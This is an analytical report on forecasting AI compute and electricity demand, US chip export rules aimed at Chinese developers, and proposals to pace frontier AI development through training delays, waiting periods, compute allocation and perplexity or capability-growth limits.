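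Inference doesn't need a large network of closely connected chips, so a company can divide it among many smaller data centers. The company can also send users' questions to regions where power is plentiful at the time. Training is harder to spread out. Google has reportedly linked training sites 15 to 50 miles apart, which might relieve one substation but could leave the whole load with the same utility.

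A shift from training to inference would change where the country needs new power lines more than how much electricity it needs. Virginia, the largest data center hub, already uses over 25% of its electricity for data centers, and EPRI estimates that the share could reach 41–59% by 2030. Up to seven other states, including Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, could pass 20%. Developers of very large training centers are moving to states with more land, available power and faster permits.

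EPRI's 2025 study compared four methods of forecasting national demand, based on chip sales, chip production and two forecasts of capital expenditure. The methods gave estimates of 30 to 70 gigawatts for US AI capacity in 2030, up from about 5. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) then raised its projections for all data centers by 60%, to 9–17% of US electricity in 2030. In the same period, the largest known training run was smaller than forecast, so a planner who used either result to adjust the other forecast would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

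### Requests for power that may never be used

Utilities usually plan from customers' requests to connect to the grid, not from forecasts of AI training. These requests are much less reliable than they look. In Texas, they total about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to figures from the state's governor reported by Utility Dive. That is six times EPRI's highest estimate for all US AI data centers in 2030. Experts told Utility Dive that a substantial portion of the requests may be speculative or duplicates.

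A company that needs only one site has good reason to apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first. A gigawatt of Grace Blackwell computing equipment provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would rent for $16–26 billion a year at 2024 prices. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, a year's delay would cost far more than the extra application fees.

Planners can assume that only a fraction of the requested capacity will be built. If that fraction were a tenth, Texas would need to supply about 43 gigawatts of new data centers. Errors in predicting individual projects might average out across the roughly 300 large projects in the state's current study, but not if those projects depend on the same few AI developers, whose spending plans could all shrink at once.

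On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers within 60 days or propose changes. In its order to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. Texas runs its own grid and has a separate process for requests of 75 megawatts or more, as Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* explains.

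Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* describes the proposed filters, which would require applicants to pay a non-refundable fee and then meet stricter tests at each stage of the study, such as project milestones or financial commitments. The Energy Department had earlier recommended penalties for withdrawing, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The central plains grid operator already has a dedicated process for large loads. Power Magazine reports that FERC approved it in January 2026 after finding that a related process for new power plants would deter speculative requests.

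Such filters remove weak applicants, but a rich developer can pass them at several sites, so utilities must compare their lists to catch duplicate requests. PJM (2026) told FERC in January that it was improving its load forecasts by looking for duplicates, having states review the figures and possibly asking a third party to check them.

### Who pays if the load never arrives

When a utility expands its network for a data center, it normally recovers the cost through charges to its customers over many years. If the data center never opens, the other customers' charges go up. FERC's preliminary view is that grid operators lack adequate protection against this. FERC's remedy, as described by Van Ness Feldman, is a standard agreement that requires a large customer to make a minimum financial contribution.

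Suppose network upgrades for a data center cost $1 billion. If the data center opens, it pays $1.2 billion over its life, and the extra $200 million lowers other customers' bills. Those customers miss out on that saving if the utility doesn't build the upgrades and the data center would have opened. If the utility builds them and the data center never opens, the customers pay whatever the developer has not guaranteed. The chance of opening at which building breaks even for them therefore depends on the guarantee, and it follows from the same formula as for a developer ordering compute.

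| Share of cost guaranteed | Customers' loss from overbuilding | Customers' loss from underbuilding | Break-even chance that the load arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $200 million | 83% |
| 50% | $500 million | $200 million | 71% |
| 90% | $100 million | $200 million | 33% |
| 100% | None | $200 million | 0% |

A utility can build on a poor forecast if the developer provides a full guarantee, because the developer then carries the risk, but it needs a very good forecast if there is no guarantee. Developers that expect to earn billions from a site should be willing to accept such terms, so the utility can probably learn something about a developer's plans if it refuses.

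A guarantee, however, is only as reliable as the company that gives it. A data center's owner may depend on a tenant that can leave, as Anthropic can leave SpaceX's sites on 90 days' notice. FERC Commissioner Chang has also warned that agreements negotiated one customer at a time may not protect other customers from unjust costs, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). FERC's orders deal with costs shifted between transmission customers, but whether a household's bill rises still depends on its state's regulators.

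The Energy Department wants grid operators to keep tracking projects after approving them. In October 2026, it argued that recording whether a project is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). These records would also show how often customers end up using the power they requested, which planners now have to guess.

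Another way to reduce the harm from a bad forecast is to connect data centers quickly and cut their supply when power runs short. PJM proposed this for large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year review would fit the pace of data center construction, but new transmission lines, if needed, typically take about ten years.

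### The chip rule of November 2026

Export controls depend on a different kind of forecast. US officials have to estimate what Chinese developers would train with American chips and what they could train without them, but can observe only the outcome under the policy they choose.

The US both loosened and tightened its chip export policy in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its review of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Exporters must show that the computing power they send to China will not exceed 50% of what they ship to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In May BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if they go to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License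 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Chinese developers could still rent remote access to chips, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a "path of least resistance" around controls on shipments. The House of Representatives passed a bill to regulate remote access in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but BIS acted first with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

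Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers that already provide this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also extended licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

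"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. By comparison, the reporting requirement for clusters in Biden's executive order began at about 50,000 H100s.

The limit covers a single data center or several that an operator has linked. A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected suppliers. The sites could count as linked if the developer joined them for one training run, but not if it used them separately to run experiments and serve customers.

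BIS (2026) announced that the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. The announcement did not include an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which outsiders would need to predict the rule's effect.

### How much compute Chinese developers use to train models

Known Chinese training runs are far smaller than Astra. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used around 10% as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to EPRI, or about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Its cluster needed only about 3 megawatts, far too little to affect grid planning. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

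Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Only the parameters used for each token add to training compute, so K3's total doesn't make it as large a training run as Astra. If K3 uses the same fraction of its parameters as K2, which had a trillion, training it on as much text as K2 would take about 8×10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on 2.8 times as much text would take about 2.4×10²⁵. These figures are guesses and leave out reinforcement learning.

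The next table gives the number of H100s that could complete each run in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

| Model | Training compute | H100s, 8-bit | H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3×10²⁴ FLOP | 560 | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4×10²⁴ FLOP | 740 | 1,500 |
| Kimi K3, low guess | 8×10²⁴ FLOP | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| Kimi K3, high guess | 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP | 4,400 | 8,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP | 175,000 | 350,000 |

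The limit of 760 H100s is close to what the Chinese runs of 2024 and 2025 needed. A developer that wanted to train a model like K3 in a foreign data center would need 2 to 12 times that many, and would therefore need a licence. So the rule could affect Chinese developers at their present scale, even though the largest American run used at least 40 times as much computing power as theirs.

Chinese developers have achieved a lot with this compute. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. Methods have improved about threefold a year, so the five months between the two models would normally reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. The reduction was larger partly because Llama did not use a mixture-of-experts design. Moonshot said that K3's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, released about a month earlier.

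But efficient developers still want more compute. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it ran short of computing power, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). By the end of July it was reportedly planning a much larger model, K4, and looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). K3 revived doubts about American companies' expensive approach, but *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) found that analysts still expected demand for compute to rise.

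Some of the efficiency also came from distillation, in this case training on the answers of more capable American models. Distillation is getting harder. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes one person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, past results overstate what Chinese developers can do in future with little compute.

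### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, and compute alone sets the schedule, a one-year gap would mean that half of Moonshot's development compute is overseas, and a longer gap would mean that more than half is.

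That share is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot would benefit if the rule looked damaging enough for officials to soften it before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. The estimate also assumes a total loss of access, but some suppliers may get licences or stay below the limit, and Moonshot might buy H200s or use Chinese chips. GLM-5.5 was already late for other reasons when the rule took effect, so Z.AI's delay does not independently confirm the estimate. Z.AI's source expects the restrictions to push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

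Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Developers would want such savings anyway, but compute restrictions give them a stronger reason to look for them.

### The forecasts behind each side of the export debate

Supporters of export controls assume that larger training runs will keep producing better models. If they do, a developer limited to a few thousand chips will fall further behind one that can use hundreds of thousands. If Moonshot were delayed by six months, frontier training runs would grow 1.7 times larger in that time at threefold annual growth, or 2.2 times larger at fivefold growth. The argument for controls weakens if developers again find, as they did in 2024, that other techniques improve models more cheaply.

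The second bet is that China will be slow to replace American chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a wager that time and innovation favored the United States. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that US officials underestimated how far Chinese companies could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too much on limits on the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could easily get around.

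Existing Chinese hardware partly supports this objection. The Huawei site at Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit arithmetic, it could in principle complete a run of 2.2×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, at least nine times the high guess for K3. Yet Moonshot still seeks Nvidia chips, which suggests that it can't get enough Chinese ones or that they work less well for training. The controls would look nearly useless in a forecast based on China's total computing power, but effective in one based on what Moonshot can obtain.

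Opponents also predict that controls will hurt American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that new restrictions on remote access would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. The harm depends partly on whether other customers would take the computing capacity that Chinese companies gave up. With chips as scarce as they were in 2026, American developers could probably use most of it, but if demand fell, the lost sales would do much more harm.

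The two American chip policies also rest on forecasts that are hard to reconcile. The remote-access rule treats the equivalent of 760 H100s as enough to matter, while the January policy could let exporters sell China half as much H200 computing power as they sell at home. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these sales increase China's ability to develop better frontier models. If exporters sell China large numbers of these chips, Moonshot could replace its rented chips with ones it owns, and its forecast of a year between releases would be too pessimistic.

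Moonshot's next model will provide little evidence about who is right. On the usual schedule it would appear around January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centers to obtain licences, so Moonshot could have trained it on the same overseas chips as before.

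## Estimating the effect of slowing or limiting training runs

In 2026 developers and lawmakers began to discuss slowing the growth of training by delaying large runs or limiting their size. Estimating the effect of such a measure requires forecasting both what developers would do without it and what they would do with it, including how they would use the chips it frees.

Suppose a law banned training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, about 11 times Astra's estimated size. The table applies three of the growth rates from the earlier projection to 2030.

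| Growth without the law | When the limit starts to bind | Largest run without the law, September 2030 | Reduction due to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73× a year | End of 2030 | 8.4×10²⁷ FLOP | None |
| 3× a year | Late 2028 | 7.6×10²⁸ FLOP | 7.6-fold |
| 5× a year | Early 2028 | 5.9×10²⁹ FLOP | 59-fold |

The same law could therefore do nothing for four years or make the largest run 59 times smaller. If shortages of power or chips slowed growth anyway, a forecaster who assumed fivefold growth would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the law.

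A developer that could not use its chips for a larger run could rent them out, serve more customers or run more experiments. Experiments already take most R&D compute, and more of them could lead to better training methods, which would offset part of the limit's effect.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects.

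Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both can be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position against its rivals and Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI arrives.

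The AI Futures Project models a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research and the research produces better systems. It estimates a policy's effect by comparing the dates of future milestones with and without the policy. Here, the run starts late, but the rest of Anthropic's research continues with help from its existing models. Anthropic loses only the extra research that the new model would have made possible during those six weeks.

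A simplified calculation shows how 42 days can shrink to 2 or 3:

**days lost = length of the delay × (1 − 1 ÷ research speed-up from the new model)**

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Days lost from a 42-day delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 8% | 3 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 100% | 21 |

In this simplified version, Lifland's result matches a case where the new model would make research only 5–8% faster than the old one does. If AI already does much of the research and the new model is far better at it, the delay sets research back more.

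The assumption most open to dispute is that later runs stay on schedule. If each run needs the same cluster and engineers, a six-week slip could delay every later model by six weeks, and the loss would be closer to 42 days than to 2. But a later start also lets a run use better training methods. If those methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 13% more out of the same chips.

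The staff transfers could also slow research in a way that a late start alone does not. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Another assumption is that Anthropic would really have started in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and compute on post-training, as part of a normal cycle. In that case the true delay could be close to zero. Another commenter replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. That is a reason to believe the start date moved, but it doesn't show how Anthropic is using its chips in the meantime, and Amodei's passage on the delay doesn't mention this.

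If Anthropic had planned to use a cluster like Astra's, with about 253,000 H100-equivalents, a six-week delay would free 255 million H100-hours, more than the estimated 185 million for the whole GPT-4.5 training run. Anthropic could recover much of the lost time by using that compute for experiments or reinforcement learning. The delay would slow capabilities progress more if Anthropic gave the compute to customers or safety researchers instead.

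The effect of a slowdown also depends on rivals. If another company would have reached a dangerous capability first, a delay at Anthropic does not change when the world first faces it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

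*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. How much they would slow depends on how heavily Chinese progress relies on American models, and the evidence from Moonshot and Z.AI is too limited to measure that reliance.

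### Why a short wait for every model could matter more

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would directly slow the feedback loop without limiting the size of training runs.

Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

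| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | |

A 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to each new model, including later ones that contribute far more to research. Research continues during the wait because developers can use the best model they have already cleared, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14 days as inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. If research stopped completely for 14 days at each of those six generations, the delay would total 84 days, more than twice the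 37 that Gould and Bostock estimate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting periods would not provide that much time. The 60–90 day estimate also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland describes as generous. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is weak evidence, since both come from the same forecasting model.

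### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Unlike a six-week delay, a long slowdown affects experiments as well as training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a long slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI completes 50% of the time. This time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The paper also uses a stricter version that requires 80% success.

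They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Better methods come from experiments, and experiments need compute. If ideas get harder to find, then after an adjustment period methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute. With the paper's estimates for OpenAI, this gives:

**growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)**

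Growth rates here are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A 64-fold increase in the time horizon would then take seven years instead of three and a half.

The 0.454 figure comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues found a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after they also adjusted for the ratio of training data to model size.

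The evidence comes from only two families, however, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The researchers also inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. As a check, they calculated from the slope that training methods improve 3.5-fold a year, which is close to other estimates. But the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the check is easy to pass.

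The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projection, as The Information reported it in September 2025. In that projection, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards and compares the results with an unbroken trend.

| Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
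| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The last row allows for the flattening at the top of the line. This flattening is too small to see clearly in the data, but allowing for it adds five years, so the dates are sensitive to small changes.

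Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has since changed its spending targets. The larger problem is that they openly assume that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits progress. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If compute growth halves but hiring continues, growth in the time horizon falls by 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that could do the work of thousands of researchers might change the result much more, and the AI Futures Project expects something of this kind.

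If compute is the bottleneck, a lasting limit on it or an ordinary chip shortage would delay advanced AI by years. If AI research can largely run on better ideas, achieving the same delay would also require limiting the use of AI in research.

### Which compute should go to safety research

A slowdown is worth more if developers use the time to make AI safer. Safety work also takes compute, which developers have to divert from serving customers or from research on more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in a mathematical model of one developer.

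The model covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. At "full speed", half the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and total compute doubles every six months. The probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, depends on two kinds of risk. One builds up with each month that a dangerous AI system is in use, and the other with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks from the time it is done, so doing it earlier protects more of the period.

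A regulator then tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two constraints. Customers can lose only a set amount of service, about two months' worth in the main case. No capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

Taking compute away from serving customers leaves the timetable unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, but less than proportionally, because in the main case the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute. Moving 10 percentage points from capability research to safety would triple the safety compute. It would also slow research by 11% and, on the model's assumptions, lengthen the 18-month period to about 19.3 months.

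The better source of safety compute depends on how much compute customers can use at the end, when capability research no longer needs its chips. If they can use more than 63.5% of all compute, a late finish hurts them a lot, and it is better to take the safety compute from customers during the period. If they can use less, some should come from capability research too. The threshold rises when the regulator allows customers to lose more service, because each further cut hurts them more.

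In Gan's main case, safety research paid for by customers and concentrated early in the period reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan presents the figures as results for a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

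The finding about which use should give up compute could easily change. If capability research took more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it would do less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. Gan notes that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in its 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. This supports taking compute from capability research, but less strongly than the figures suggest, because the 73% also includes safety research and any idle chips.

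### Limiting one run or all research

A government that wanted to slow progress could limit several different things, and each would require different information.

| What the law limits | What a regulator would need to see | Hardest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one run | Chips, duration, number format and utilisation, at every site the run uses | Where one run ends and the next begins |
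| Compute for capability research | All the chips a developer owns or rents, and what each group is doing | Which research counts as safety research |
| Use of new models in research | A digital fingerprint of each model's weights, and records of internal use | Which models are different enough to need a new wait |
| Perplexity | The model before post-training, its training code and data, and a common test | Whether the developer has hidden some of the model's ability |
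| Growth in capability | Test results for unreleased models | Which tests to use, and how to compare results over time |

A limit on the compute used in a single training run is the easiest to specify, since existing laws already set thresholds on that quantity. The formula from Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of its effect. The next table assumes that final runs use a tenth of R&D compute, the share used in one of their checks. It compares halving all R&D compute with halving only the compute for final runs and giving the freed compute to experiments.

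| Limit | Long-run effect on the time horizon | Equivalent delay at the past pace |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs halved | 25% shorter | 2.9 months |
| All R&D compute halved | 46% shorter | 6.2 months |

The limit on final runs achieves nearly half the delay while moving only 5% of R&D compute. It looks efficient because the formula assumes that developers can replace a large run only with better methods. In practice, they could also get around the limit with more post-training or inference, as they can with existing compute thresholds, and the limit would weaken every year as methods improved.

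Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting all compute for capability research instead. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, reallocation cuts capability research from 64% of a company's compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. Gan's formula gives a somewhat shorter delay of about nine months. It implies that an 18-month period would last about 27 months if capability research fell from 64% of compute to 15%. Both estimates depend heavily on how much research slows when it has less compute, which nobody has measured at this scale.

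Auditors could probably see how many chips a company has and whether they are training models or answering users, but judging the purpose of research is much harder. A team that studies how to make a model follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful, and a company close to its cap has a reason to call such work safety research. Answering users can also contribute to training if the company trains later models on the resulting conversations. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure therefore includes how much of the compute used to answer users produced training data.

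*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to check that developers observe a waiting period. A developer would file a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. The hash would show whether the developer later changed the weights, but the auditor would still need records from inside the company to know what employees used.

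### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers base common limits partly on perplexity. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Analysts then calculate:

**loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)**

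**perplexity = e^loss**

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

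Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a given perplexity limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The main advantage over a compute limit is that perplexity reflects better methods as well as larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

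Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. The Rupture Brief notes that in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

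A limit on loss could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous than larger pretraining runs. This is the most serious objection, because the limit would change the kind of training developers do as well as the amount. OpenAI made a similar shift without any limit in 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning became the cheaper way to improve its models.

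Kaplan also notes that companies' figures are not comparable, since each uses its own code as the test. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a common test for all developers.

They worry more that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one, such as training data that makes a model slightly worse at the test. Auditors might have to read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Even honest companies could disagree about the rules, for instance if one trained its model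 to predict several tokens at once.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang", meaning progress that developers have made but are not allowed to use. If methods kept improving threefold a year during a two-year limit, a developer would be ready to train nine times as efficiently when the limit ended. If it had also kept adding chips, it could return to the old trend with its first unrestricted run. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could make the same jump earlier. Other limits have similar problems, since a developer that has moved chips to customers can move them back. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because they expect the time gained to outweigh the faster progress afterwards, and because developers could later add limits on other stages of training.

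### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In principle, such limits avoid the choice between compute and perplexity because they apply to capability growth itself, however a developer achieves it.

A growth limit needs a unit, a starting point and measurements precise enough to show a violation. METR's time horizon is one possible unit. If a regulator allowed it to double once a year and a developer continued to double it every seven months, the developer's models would exceed the permitted level almost immediately, but they would take about 17 months to reach twice the level permitted at that time. If the measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, the regulator could not prove a violation any sooner.

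The regulator would also have to test models before release, because developers can use a model for their own research months before the public gets it. The evaluators that the draft would place inside companies could do this testing if they had access to the newest models. They would also need enough time and compute to bring out each model's full abilities, because a model that has had little post-training, or little time to work on each task, can look much weaker than it will be a few weeks later.

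Loss could help evaluators even if it would be a poor basis for a legal limit. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An evaluator who saw an unexpectedly low loss would know to prepare harder tests before the developer began reinforcement learning.
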